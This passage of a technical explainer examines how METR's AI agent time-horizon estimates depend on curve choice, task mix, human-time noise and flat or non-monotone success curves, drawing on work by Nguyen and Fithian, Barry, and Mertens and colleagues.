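Sharing may not be the whole explanation, because METR's splines also had 15 knots and METR fitted them by squared error instead of log loss. Sharing also adds results without adding tasks. If the ten-minute tasks in the suite happen to be unusually hard, most agents will do badly on them, and the spline will be too low for ten-minute tasks in general.

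### Difficulty that human time misses

Under Model 1, all tasks with the same human time are equally difficult. Model 2 gives each task $i$ a difficulty of its own, $\theta_i$, which is latent, meaning that the model infers it from the agents' results:

$$\theta_i = f(\log_2 T_i) + \xi_{F(i)} + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $T_i$ is the task's human time and $f$ is a spline of the same type as before. The term $\xi_{F(i)}$ is an effect shared by the whole task family. If crosswords are harder for agents than expected from their human times, this term raises the difficulty of all crossword tasks. The last term, $\varepsilon_i$, is specific to the task. Both effects follow normal distributions centred on zero, and their spread can vary with human time. The family effect replaces METR's $1/\sqrt{n}$ weights, which were a rule of thumb.

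Model 2 also allows for correlation between an agent's repeated runs at the same task. As in the model that METR combined with a ceiling, the runs share a success rate that varies around an expected value, here $\sigma(\alpha_j - \beta\theta_i)$. A single parameter $\rho$ sets the correlation between runs. If $\rho$ were 0.5, six runs would carry about as much information as 1.7 independent runs, from $6/(1+5\times 0.5)$.

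Getting a success curve out of Model 2 takes another step, because tasks of the same length now differ in difficulty. One has to average the success rate over that spread:

$$p_j(t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\alpha_j - \beta\theta)\big],$$

where $\theta$ is the difficulty of a new task from a new family with human time $t$. Averaging pulls the success rate towards 50%. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty for its length, and that differences in difficulty move the log odds with a standard deviation of 1.5. Its average success rate at that length is then only about 73%. At 50% the averaging makes no difference, so the spread in difficulty shortens the 80% horizon but leaves the 50% horizon alone.

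Nguyen and Fithian fit the model by estimating difficulties and abilities with the current version of $f$, refitting $f$ to those estimates, and repeating. They also tried a simpler two-stage procedure that first estimates difficulties from the agents' results alone and then regresses those difficulties on human time. It did nearly as well as Models 1 and 2.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

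On METR's 228 tasks, the fitted $f$ is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are barely harder for AI agents. The logistic model uses a straight line throughout, so it can't capture this flat stretch.

This means that the same proportional increase in the horizon can require different amounts of improvement. Going from three minutes to 30 and going from 30 minutes to five hours are both tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart, but Nguyen and Fithian conclude that the first is much easier. Suppose the log odds of success fall by 0.55 per doubling of human time outside the flat stretch, as for the agent in the earlier examples, and by a tenth of that inside it. Lengthening the horizon from three minutes to 30 would then take an improvement of 0.18 in log odds, enough to raise a 50% chance of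 success on a task to 55%. Lengthening it from 30 minutes to five hours would take an improvement of 1.83, enough to raise a 50% chance to 86%.

The same arithmetic makes horizons in the flat part of the curve hard to estimate precisely. An error of 0.1 in an agent's estimated ability would change a horizon of several hours by about 13%, but it could change a five-minute horizon by a factor of 3.5.

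Nguyen and Fithian also plot each agent's predicted success at seven fixed task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, against its release date. If human time predicts success well, the seven lines should be well separated. Most are, but the lines for four-minute and 15-minute tasks run close together. An agent with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly better than one with a four-minute horizon at any of the seven lengths. Human time is still a strong predictor of difficulty over the whole suite. Its weakness between four and 15 minutes mainly affects agents of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons fell in or near that range.

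### Held-out scores

To test the two models, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups of similar size and held out each group in turn. They used four scores, including the log loss and the Brier score.

The other two score the horizons directly. The horizon for a success rate of $q$ incurs a penalty of $q$ for each failure on a shorter task and $1-q$ for each success on a longer one. For the 80% horizon, these penalties are 0.8 and 0.2. If the agent's true success rate on a task is $p$, placing the horizon beyond that task adds $q(1-p)$ to the expected penalty, and placing it short of the task adds $(1-q)p$. These are equal when $p = q$, so the expected penalty is lowest when the horizon is at the task length where the true success rate is $q$. Because the penalty is noisy at any single success rate, Nguyen and Fithian averaged it from 45% to 55% for the 50% horizon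 and from 75% to 85% for the 80% horizon.

Each of the four scores was calculated with three sets of weights. One counts every task equally, one counts every task family equally, and METR's square-root weights lie in between. Both models had better point estimates than the shared-slope logistic on all 12 resulting measures.

The splines' wins on all twelve measures are weaker evidence than twelve independent wins would be, because all the measures use the same runs on the same tasks. A real flat stretch should improve the splines' scores on most of the measures at once, but so would a lucky division of the families. The pattern across agents is better evidence, because much of the gain came from six agents with METR horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, where a flat stretch ought to matter most. Some of their new horizons fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For most individual agents,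 the difference in score was too small to distinguish from zero, so the case for the splines depends on pooling the agents.

When Nguyen and Fithian calculated the penalty at every success rate, the two new models did better than the baseline almost everywhere above 40%, but had no such clear advantage below that. For the most capable agents, all three models gave nearly the same success curves. Replacing the straight line with a spline therefore changes the horizon estimates for around 2023 and 2024 more than the latest ones.

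### Horizon or ability

Models 1 and 2 estimate each agent's ability, $\alpha_j$, before converting it into a horizon. Nguyen and Fithian took the abilities from Model 2, skipped the conversion, and stretched and shifted them to match METR's published horizons on a log scale. The rescaled abilities match METR's horizons almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$), and more closely than Model 2's own horizons do.

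The likely reason is that the logistic fit uses an agent's results on every task. The flat stretch covers about four of the suite's nearly 17 doublings, so treating it as sloped barely changes the estimate of overall ability. Doing so matters only when one converts that ability into minutes. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the match would not have held if $f$ had been further from a straight line.

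Nguyen and Fithian argue that if the conversion really does bend, METR's published numbers are not strictly time horizons, though they are still good measures of ability. That seems right. Someone who wants to know how long a task GPT-4o could do half the time should use the spline. Someone who wants to know how fast agents have improved can keep using METR's chart, since steady growth on it corresponds to steady growth in ability. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend.

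### What flexibility costs

A flexible curve usually gives wider confidence intervals, as the independent analyst's local regression did. That analysis also gave no single best estimate. The analyst checked a fine grid of task lengths, kept those where the data could not rule out a 50% success rate, and plotted the median of that range.

Flexible curves also depend more on which tasks the suite contains at each length, and even the logistic fit is sensitive to this. When METR left out the 34 publicly available tasks, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. The drop came almost entirely from removing the five RE-Bench tasks, which all have a human time of eight hours. Opus 4.6 is unusually good at these tasks, and METR suspects that this is due to chance in a small set, since Anthropic said it had not trained on them. A rolling average or local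 regression would give those five tasks even more influence over the success rate near eight hours, and might show a bump there because the tasks involve machine learning research, not because of their length.

A shared spline depends less on any one agent's strengths, but it can't separate the effects of task length and subject matter. The flat stretch could mean that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI agents in general. It could also mean that METR's shorter tasks in that range are unusually hard, or its longer ones unusually easy. Holding out task families guards against a bend that only one or two families produce, but not against bias in how METR chose its tasks, because the held-out families come from the same suite.

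Flexible methods are not much help beyond the longest task. Isotonic regression and rolling averages give no estimates past the end of the data. The type of spline that Nguyen and Fithian use continues as a straight line, so past 30 hours it makes the same assumption as the logistic curve. They see no reason in advance for longer tasks to follow that line, and warn that difficulty might flatten out or steepen again. Such a bend could show up in the much longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues describe in TH2, provided the human times for those tasks are good enough.

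Isotonic regression and monotone splines still assume that success never rises with task length, so they miss any rise that does occur. In the five-group example, success fell from 60% to 48% and then rose to 78%, but the isotonic fit showed a constant 62% across all three groups. A monotone spline would also flatten a real dip and recovery, so the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes might hide a range where agents do better on longer tasks. Only a method that allows the curve to rise, such as a rolling average or local regression, could detect it.

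## Does success really fall steadily with task length?

Across METR's whole suite, success clearly falls as tasks take humans longer. Kwa and colleagues averaged each task's success rate over all the AI systems they tested. The average dropped by about seven percentage points with each doubling of human time, and human time accounted for 83% of the variation between tasks.

The critique *How to game the METR plot* objected that this line fits only the SWAA questions, which take people under a minute. A reader refitted the line to the longer tasks alone. The slope barely changed, from 7.2 points per doubling to 7.6, but the share of variation explained dropped to 51%. A METR author replied that narrowing the range of lengths always lowers this share. Among tasks that all take 47 minutes, for example, human time would explain none of the variation.

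That reply explains much of the drop but probably not all of it. If the tasks were spread evenly in log time, with the same slope and scatter throughout, leaving out SWAA would have lowered the share only to about 67%. Tasks longer than a minute therefore seem to vary more around the line than SWAA questions do. Success still clearly falls with length overall. The evidence against a steady fall comes from a few task lengths, and from some domains outside software where length has little effect on success.

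### The jump at one minute

Success drops abruptly between the SWAA questions and the HCAST tasks, the shortest of which take about a minute. GPT-3 is an extreme case, scoring 65% on SWAA and zero on HCAST. The horizon can still be defined because success falls as tasks get longer, but the drop is steeper than the fitted curves allow.

Part of the jump comes from a gap in the suite's task lengths. Kwa and colleagues aimed SWAA at tasks of two to 15 seconds, while most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes. Task length doubles four times between 15 seconds and four minutes, so with a slope of 0.8, the odds of success would fall ninefold across that gap even on a smooth curve.

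Differences in timing can't explain the rest, because they work in the opposite direction. METR's staff answered the SWAA questions in a web app whose clock started only after they had read the general instructions. The contractors' times on HCAST included reading the instructions. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit. Subtracting that time would make the HCAST tasks closer in length to the SWAA ones without changing the agents' results, so the jump would be steeper.

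The format of the tasks is a better explanation. A SWAA question needs one short answer, and METR shows the AI system a few solved examples first. On an HCAST task, an agent has to work through a command line, often over many steps. An early system might have had the knowledge to solve a task and still been unable to operate the computer. The suite switches from one format to the other at a task length of about one minute, so success could drop there even if length had no effect.

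### The dip at two to four hours

A success rate that drops and then recovers as tasks get longer is a more serious problem. The original suite had 14 tasks of one to four hours, according to *How to game the METR plot*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60% of the time on the one-to-two-hour tasks and never on the six tasks of two to four hours, but it completed some tasks that took people more than four hours.

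Six tasks are too few to establish a dip. Those failures had already pulled down the fitted curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which still gives it about a 26% chance of success on a task of just under three hours. An agent's runs at one task mostly pass or fail together, so six tasks amount to roughly six trials. If those trials were independent, the chance of failing all six would be about 17%. Most of the tasks relied on similar skills, which would make that chance higher.

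Finding the same dip in other agents would not be fully independent evidence, because different AI systems tend to complete the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues report an average correlation of about 0.73 between systems in which tasks they complete. If the six tasks happen to be hard for their length, most agents will do badly on them.

The critic suspected a different cause. Most of the six tasks were capture-the-flag contests, in which the contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system. Anthropic might have avoided training Claude on such tasks because the skill is easy to misuse. The critic had no direct evidence of this, but the idea is testable. If the critic is right, OpenAI's agents should show a smaller dip, because OpenAI has openly aimed its Codex systems at cybersecurity.

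Claude Opus 4.5 improved most on tasks beyond the dip. One reader of the post estimated by eye from a chart that its success rates were about a month ahead of the trend for earlier Claude systems on tasks of two to four hours, on trend at four to eight hours, and three months ahead at eight to 16 hours. These rough estimates fit a pattern in which results at eight hours depend on something besides task length.

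### Opus 4.6 and the eight-hour tasks

That pattern became much clearer with Claude Opus 4.6's results on the five RE-Bench tasks, which are all assigned a human time of eight hours. Opus 4.5 had already passed every run on one of them. METR found the following success rates on the other four.

| RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small language model to be a good chatbot | 0% | 100% |
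| Get an older AI system to solve programming contest problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Predict the best settings for a large training run from small ones | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a language model with scrambled word embeddings | 50% | 100% |

The fitted curve for Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of a little over an hour. It predicts about 56% success at eight hours. The agent therefore did better on these eight-hour tasks than its curve predicts for one-hour tasks.

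Without the 34 public tasks, which include all of RE-Bench, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 is 7 hours and 11 minutes. Removing these tasks moved most other agents' 50% horizons by only 5% to 10%, sometimes upwards, but lowered many recent agents' 80% horizons.

Anthropic denies training on these tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized them. Training on similar problems is harder to rule out. The goal of every RE-Bench task is to get the best possible score on some measure, and Opus 4.6 also did particularly well on other optimization tasks in Anthropic's own tests. METR pointed out in January 2026 that any task a program can score can also be used for training.

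The lower figure is not necessarily more accurate. If Opus 4.6 is good at optimization, dropping RE-Bench leaves a real strength out of the estimate. The two horizons are based on different mixtures of tasks, and both lie well inside the original 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

### How a change of mix can make success rise

A suite's overall success rate can rise with task length even if success falls with length on every type of task. Suppose an agent finds type A tasks harder than type B tasks, and does worse on longer tasks of both types. If most of the three-hour tasks are type A and most of the eight-hour tasks are type B, the agent's overall success rate can be higher at eight hours than at three.

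| | 3 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Success on type A | 50% | 30% |
| Success on type B | 95% | 85% |
| Share of tasks that are type A | 90% | 10% |
| Overall success | 54.5% | 79.5% |

The overall success rate at three hours is $0.9 \times 50\% + 0.1 \times 95\% = 54.5\%$. At eight hours it is $0.1 \times 30\% + 0.9 \times 85\% = 79.5\%$. With the three-hour mix at both lengths, success would have fallen by 19 points, to 35.5%. The change of mix adds 44 points, which turns the fall into a 25-point rise. A much smaller change would still hide the decline: if type B made up 45% of the eight-hour tasks instead of 90%, overall success would be about the same at both lengths.

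This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. It could occur in METR's suite, where cybersecurity contests are prominent among tasks of two to four hours and machine learning research is prominent at eight. METR acknowledges that the results depend heavily on which types of task happen to be common at a given length. It considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

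Training on particular kinds of task can strengthen the effect. An agent trained heavily on machine learning problems should improve on them at many lengths. If a suite's machine learning problems cluster at eight hours, the improvement will look like a bump in the success curve at eight hours.

Errors in human times could produce a similar pattern. Random errors of the same size across all tasks mostly flatten a success curve, but errors that differ between groups of tasks can also bend it. HCAST times leave out people who failed, so a three-hour label could understate how hard a task is for people. The fixed eight-hour times for RE-Bench don't have this bias.

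Elsewhere, METR has corrected human times by dividing them by the share of people who succeeded. For a three-hour task that 40% of people completed, the corrected time would be 7.5 hours. Correcting the HCAST times this way could move some failures out of the two-to-four-hour range and make the dip shallower. Estimated times are also a problem, because most of the longest tasks have no measured time. If experts label some two-hour tasks as eight hours, agents will seem to do surprisingly well at eight hours.

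### Longer videos and more expensive jobs

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the logistic curve to nine existing benchmarks, including mathematics contests, programming problems and computer use. METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half of the AI systems had a slope below 0.25 per doubling of task length. At that slope, each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28. On METR's own suite, the average slope is about 0.6, which multiplies the odds by 1.8.

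Questions about videos failed this test. On Video-MME, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If we take one minute and 45 minutes as typical lengths, each doubling in length multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.15. METR calculated that at this rate success would not fall below 50% until the videos were more than 1,000 minutes long.

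On LongVideoBench, success sometimes rose with length. AI systems usually scored lower on videos of 8 to 15 seconds than on videos of 15 to 60 seconds. GPT-4o's score dropped by only 10% across video lengths from 8 seconds to an hour.

Most of a long video may be irrelevant to the question, so METR also tried CG-Bench, which records the total length of the segments needed for each answer. METR ran GPT-4o-mini on all 3,000 questions. Success fell by 0.9 percentage points for each doubling of the relevant length, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3. Irrelevant footage therefore doesn't explain why length has so little effect on success.

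None of this is direct evidence about human time, because a person can skip through an hour of footage and answer in a few minutes. METR suspects that the number of steps in a video question doesn't grow with the length of the video, because the questions stay about the same length. A success curve plotted against the time people need to answer might be much steeper, but METR could not find data on those times.

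On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, o1 did not do significantly worse on more expensive jobs. This result is harder to explain, because a job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes, and the work resembles METR's own tasks. METR still had no explanation in January 2026. Price may be a poor measure of how long a job takes, or a job's length may be a poor predictor of how difficult o1 found it.

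The curve can also flatten as AI systems improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the time humans needed seemed to predict success well for GPT-4 Turbo but poorly for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a system answers nearly everything correctly, its few remaining failures may have little to do with length. METR suggested errors in the answer key as one possible cause of this pattern in o3-mini, another strong system.

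Success did fall clearly with length on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems, and on mock papers for the AIME, an American mathematics contest, so the decline is not unique to METR's suite. But the study can't show how common the decline is, because METR excluded benchmarks where the relationship was weak and assumed a slope of 0.6 where it had only an overall score. METR says it would still need results on individual tasks to test the relationship on benchmarks including OSWorld, WebArena and MATH.

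### Tasks from across the labour market

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested the relationship between task length and success on a much wider range of work. The study started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation, and kept those for which GPT-4 estimated that AI could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then wrote examples of each task, about 150 words long and containing all the information needed to do it. The final data cover 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks.

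Five of 41 AI systems answered each example, in at most 700 words. A worker with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9 without being told AI had written them, and reported how long the task would take a person. Mertens and colleagues counted a rating of 7 or more as a success, meaning a manager would accept the answer without edits. By that standard, 60% of the 60,845 answers succeeded.

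Success fell only slightly with task length. A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans lowered the log odds of success by 0.27, which takes a 60% success rate down to about 53%. When Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's original data, they found a fall of 1.08 for the same increase, or 0.99 without the shortest tasks. Curves fitted to METR's agents one at a time are steeper still, with an average slope of about 0.6 per doubling, or about 2 per tenfold increase.

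The slopes also differed between job families. Half of the 22 had a statistically significant decline. Five had a slight rise, but none was distinguishable from zero, and the largest, in farming, fishing and forestry, was based on only 175 ratings. The estimate for healthcare practitioners is more informative because it is based on 5,235 ratings. Their estimated decline was 0.06 with a standard error of 0.07, so any real effect of length must be small. These results are good evidence that some curves are flat, but not that any of them rise.

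Errors in the reported times probably flattened the curve, but they are unlikely to explain most of the difference from METR's result. Mertens and colleagues calculated that the typical report would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 for errors alone to reduce a slope of 1.08 to 0.27. METR's figures for its own expert estimates imply a typical error of about a factor of two. Workers judging a short description may be less accurate than METR's experts, but their typical error is unlikely to be as large as mistaking a one-hour task for one that takes five and a half hours.

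Pooling 41 AI systems of different strengths could also have flattened the curve, but with few exceptions the curves for individual systems were no steeper. The 700-word limit should have made the curve steeper, because it would hurt answers to long tasks most.

Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task matters more. METR's tasks have definite right answers, while much ordinary work can be done acceptably in many ways. Subject matter alone does not explain the difference, because computer and mathematical jobs had a decline of only 0.29, close to the overall figure. The format of the survey may be just as important. For one-hour and 20-hour tasks alike, the AI system received a short description with everything it needed and had to give a short written answer. As with the video questions, the AI system's work may have grown much less than the human time.

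### When the curve crosses 50% more than once, or never

A horizon is easy to interpret when success falls steadily from high on short tasks to low on long ones. Suppose instead that an agent succeeds 80% of the time at one hour, 40% at three hours, 65% at eight hours and 30% at 30 hours. If we join these points with straight lines in log time, success crosses 50% at about 2.3, 4.4 and 14 hours.

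All three lengths fit the usual description of a 50% horizon. Someone deciding which tasks to delegate would want the shortest, since the agent succeeds at least half the time on everything below it, while someone worried about what the agent might be capable of would want the longest. The middle length is of little use because success is rising there.

The standard fit would give none of them. A two-parameter logistic curve fitted to the four points, with equal weight on each, has a 50% horizon of 7.2 hours, but the lines through the data give a success rate of about 62% at that length. The fitted horizon is a reasonable summary of the agent's overall performance, but the agent doesn't succeed half the time on tasks of that length.

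If this suite stopped at eight hours, the curve would cross 50% only twice and end above it. We could then say that the agent first drops below 50% at 2.3 hours, but not where it does so for the last time.

Nguyen and Fithian rule out such cases by assuming that success falls strictly with task length, so each success rate corresponds to exactly one length. The assumption also matters for their held-out scores, which equate "shorter than the horizon" with "more than 50% likely to succeed". In the example, a three-hour task is shorter than the last crossing, but the agent will probably fail it.

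Their definition also averages over the tasks that exist at each length, so the assumption is about the collection of tasks as well as the agent. In the mixing example, success strictly falls with length within each task type but rises overall. The agent has a separate, well-defined horizon on each type, but the combined suite violates the assumption.

A success curve may also never cross 50% within the suite. If an agent still succeeds 60% of the time on the longest tasks, the data show only that its horizon is longer than those tasks. A logistic curve that falls with task length will still give a horizon estimate, because it continues down to 50% beyond the data. This is one reason to distrust horizons near the long end of a suite.

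A nearly flat success curve still has a horizon, but the number means little. The overall curve that Mertens and colleagues fitted implies a 50% horizon of about 100 hours and an 80% horizon of less than three seconds. Raising the success rate at that 50% horizon to 52%, with the same slope, would double the horizon. For legal work, the success rate was 49.8% and the slope was indistinguishable from zero, so the 50% horizon could be almost any length.

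Growth in such horizons can also look misleadingly fast. For the leading systems in the survey, the task length they could handle at a fixed success rate doubled every 2.7 months, while their success rate at a fixed length rose by eight to ten percentage points a year. Mertens and colleagues prefer the second measure because, when the curve is flat, small improvements in success rate produce huge changes in length. METR similarly suggests reporting just the percentage score in domains where longer tasks aren't harder.

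### Telling a real reversal from an artefact

Success can rise with human time, because tasks that are harder for people aren't always harder for machines. A reader of *How to game the METR plot* gave the example of a calculator with a ten-digit display. It can multiply two five-digit numbers, which takes 25 single-digit multiplications by hand, but it can't multiply an 11-digit number by a one-digit number, which takes only 11, because the answer doesn't fit on the display. The calculator therefore succeeds at the task that takes a person longer and fails at the shorter one.

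To find out whether agents have reversals like this, METR would need to vary task length while keeping the type of task the same. Some task families, such as crosswords of different sizes, already do this on a small scale. If success fell with length within nearly every family but rose when the families were pooled, the mix of task types would explain the rise. A rise within many unrelated families would be evidence of a real reversal.

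Analysts can also recalculate the success rate using the same mix of task types at every length. In the earlier example, an equal mix of types A and B gives 72.5% at three hours and 57.5% at eight, so the apparent rise disappears. But this works only if the suite has enough tasks of each type at both lengths. If all the eight-hour tasks were machine learning research and all the three-hour tasks were cybersecurity, no reweighting could separate the effect of length from the effect of type.

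Researchers would also need to check the human times by having people attempt the tasks on both sides of the suspected dip under the same rules. If the "eight-hour" tasks turned out to take two hours, the dip would be a labelling error. Keeping the new tasks private would guard against memorization, and comparing agents from several companies would help show the effect of training on particular skills.

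All of this would take far more tasks than the current suite has. If an agent either always passes or always fails each task, detecting a rise from 40% to 65% with 80% power would take about 60 independent tasks at each length, and detecting a rise from 45% to 60% would take about 170. METR reports that TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the original suite. Extra runs on the same tasks would help little. The new tasks should be chosen before anyone knows how agents perform on them, because a dip is easy to find by looking through many lengths after the results are in.

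## How far the choice of curve moves the reported horizons

Even where success falls steadily with task length, the estimated horizon depends partly on which curve is fitted. The choice mattered little while agents' horizons were near the middle of the range of task lengths in METR's suite. By early 2026 the strongest agents were passing many of the longest tasks, and their horizons had become more sensitive to the details of the analysis. Barry measured that sensitivity in the March 2026 note for METR by refitting the results of 20 agents with eleven alternatives to the usual curve.

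### Eleven other fits

Five of the alternatives change the curve: the same slope for all agents, the ceiling of 0.995, that ceiling combined with correlated attempts, a Cauchy curve, and a Weibull curve. Two more keep the logistic and Cauchy curves but minimize squared error instead of log loss. The last four use no fixed formula: LOESS, a monotone spline, isotonic regression, and a rolling average. Barry wanted to show how widely the results could vary, did not spend long on any one method, and warned that some of the fits might contain mistakes.

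Barry assumed a correlation of 0.1 between an agent's attempts at the same task, which makes eight attempts count as about 4.7 independent ones. The true correlation is probably much higher, because an agent's attempts at a task often all pass or all fail.

Switching from log loss to squared error changes which runs most affect the slope. For a logistic curve, it multiplies each run's pull on the slope by $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted chance of success. This factor is close to zero when $p$ is near 0 or 1. For the agent in the earlier examples, with a 50% horizon of eight hours and a slope of 0.8, a failure on a three-second task pulls on the slope 21 times as hard as a failure on a four-hour task under log loss, whereas under squared error the four-hour failure pulls 17 times as hard.

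For Claude Opus 4.6, reasonable methods gave horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. Across recent agents, the alternative methods lowered 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. Estimates changed less for most other agents, whose horizons were further from the length of the longest tasks in the suite. Estimates for later agents should be even more sensitive to the choice of method. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page in May 2026, it also added the warning about horizons above 16 hours.

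These differences are small compared with the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6, which runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval reflects the choice of tasks, which often changes the horizon by a factor of two in either direction. A different set of tasks could move the horizon either way, but most of the alternative fits shortened the 50% horizon and lengthened the 80% horizon. The published figures for the strongest agents may therefore be biased as well as imprecise.

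The bias comes mainly from the slope. Barry's note gives enough detail to work out the horizons of Opus 4.6 under four of the curves:

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Logistic, own slope, ceiling 0.995 | 11.2 hours | 77 minutes |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 68 minutes |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 hours | 96 minutes |

Replacing the logistic with a Weibull curve barely changes the 50% or 80% horizon. Using the slope shared by all agents instead of Opus 4.6's own lowers its 50% horizon by 30% and raises its 80% horizon by more than a third. The horizons in the table imply a slope of about 0.6 for Opus 4.6 alone and 0.84 for all agents together. Removing the short-task failures in Barry's test also made the curve steeper and had similar effects on both horizons.

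### Predicting the missing families

Barry tested which curves predict best by removing one agent's attempts at one task family at a time, refitting the curve and predicting the missing results. With about 80 families and 20 agents, there were about 1,600 such tests for each type of curve. Barry scored the predictions by squared error and by log loss, using the same square-root weights as in the main fit.

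The shared-slope logistic won on both scores. LOESS, the Weibull curve and most of the other logistic versions did about equally well behind it.

The test is slightly biased towards the shared slope. Barry removed only one agent's attempts at a time, so the other agents' results on the missing family still helped to set the shared slope but not the separate fits. The bias is slight because the shared slope is a single number, which can't hold much information about one family. Nguyen and Fithian removed the bias by holding out each family for all agents at once, and the shared slope still predicted better.

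The curve with the best predictions also gives the lowest 50% horizon in the table, which is weak evidence that 12 hours is too long. The prediction scores average over 20 agents and every task length, so a shared slope could do well on average and still be wrong for Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 really does fail more easy tasks than other agents with similar overall scores, its shallow slope reflects how it performs, and a curve with a shared slope would miss that difference.

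### Two points in common, different tails

The curves in Barry's comparison differ in both shape and slope. To isolate the effect of shape, we can make several curves pass through the same two points and then read off their other horizons. The agent from the earlier examples has a 50% horizon of 480 minutes and an 80% horizon of 84.9 minutes. The natural logarithm of their ratio is 1.733, which fixes the second parameter of each curve.

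For the logistic curve the slope is $\ln 4/1.733 = 0.8$. The 99% horizon is

$$480\left(\frac{1}{0.99}-1\right)^{1/0.8} = 480 \times 0.0101^{1.25} = 1.5 \text{ minutes}.$$

The probit curve reaches 80% when its argument is 0.842, so its width is $s = 1.733/0.842 = 2.06$. It reaches 99% at 2.326, which gives

$$480\,e^{-2.326\times 2.06} = 4.0 \text{ minutes}.$$

For the Weibull curve, $k = \ln(0.322)/\ln(84.9/480) = 0.654$, and the 99% horizon is

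$$480\left(\log_2\frac{1}{0.99}\right)^{1/0.654} = 480 \times 0.0145^{1.529} = 0.74 \text{ minutes}.$$

The Cauchy curve has $\beta = \tan(0.3\pi)/1.733 = 0.794$. Its 99% horizon is

$$480\,e^{-\tan(0.49\pi)/0.794} = 480\,e^{-40.1} \text{ minutes},$$

or about a tenth of a trillionth of a second. The same formulas give the other horizons:

| Success rate | Probit | Logistic | Weibull | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
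| 99% | 4.0 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 0.74 minutes | effectively zero |
| 95% | 16 minutes | 12 minutes | 9 minutes | 10 seconds |
| 90% | 34 minutes | 31 minutes | 27 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 80% | 85 minutes | 85 minutes | 85 minutes | 85 minutes |
| 50% | 8 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 20% | 45 hours | 45 hours | 29 hours | 45 hours |
| 10% | 112 hours | 125 hours | 50 hours | 385 hours |

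At 90% success, the probit, logistic and Weibull horizons are within 30% of each other. At 99%, the longest of the three is more than five times the shortest. The Cauchy horizon diverges from the others at a much lower success rate, but strong systems' near-perfect scores on the SWAA questions are evidence against that curve. The 10% horizon, which matters to someone worried about a one-in-ten chance of success, is 50 hours with the Weibull curve and 125 hours with the logistic, and TH1.1 has no tasks of either length.

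If a Weibull and a logistic curve have the same 50% and 80% horizons, the Weibull 99% horizon is about half the logistic one. Ord put it at one twentieth, based on Gus Hamilton's separate fits of the two curves. Much of that gap must come from the fits disagreeing before the tails begin. If a Weibull curve with $k = 0.6$, Ord's typical value, and a logistic curve share only the 50% horizon, their 99% horizons differ twentyfold when the logistic slope is about 1.13. Their 80% horizons then already differ by a factor of 1.9. If the 80% horizons also matched, the 99% horizons would differ by a factor of only 2.2.

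Barry's separate fits for Opus 4.6 differ much less. Extended to 99% success, the logistic curve gives about 19 seconds and the Weibull about 8. The gap is thus not always a factor of 20, but Ord's conclusion that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain still holds. Neither Opus 4.6 figure is a believable measurement, since a handful of failures on easy tasks could change it severalfold.

METR does not report 99% horizons, partly because they would be very sensitive to choices of method. It still expects them to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two trends are so alike. This expectation is reasonable if the success curve keeps its shape as agents improve, because all the horizons would then grow by the same factor. It could be wrong if agents' careless mistakes became rarer at a different pace from their failures on hard tasks.

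### Noise in the human times

Hilton had expected errors in the human times to flatten the fitted curves. On a natural log scale, Barry put the standard deviation of those errors at 0.78 for one human attempt, $0.78/\sqrt{n}$ for the average of $n$ attempts, and 1.05 for an expert's estimate.

The probit curve shows the size of the effect most simply. If the true curve has width $s$ and the errors have standard deviation $e$, success plotted against the recorded times follows a curve of width

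$$\sqrt{s^2+e^2},$$

at least in the middle of a suite whose tasks are spread evenly in log time. The probit curve in the last table has $s = 2.06$ and an 80% horizon of 85 minutes. With four successful timings per task, the measured 80% horizon would be 82 minutes. With one timing it would be 75 minutes, and with only an expert's estimate 69. The 50% horizon would stay at eight hours.

The 50% horizon also moves when it is close to the length of the suite's longest tasks, because the longest recorded times are more likely to be too long than too short. If experts estimated the length of a hundred tasks that really take eight hours, errors of this size would put about ten of the estimates above 30 hours. An agent that passes half of all eight-hour tasks would pass about half of those ten, and the fit would count these as successes on tasks longer than 30 hours. Underestimates would balance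 this only if the suite also had many tasks that really take far more than 30 hours.

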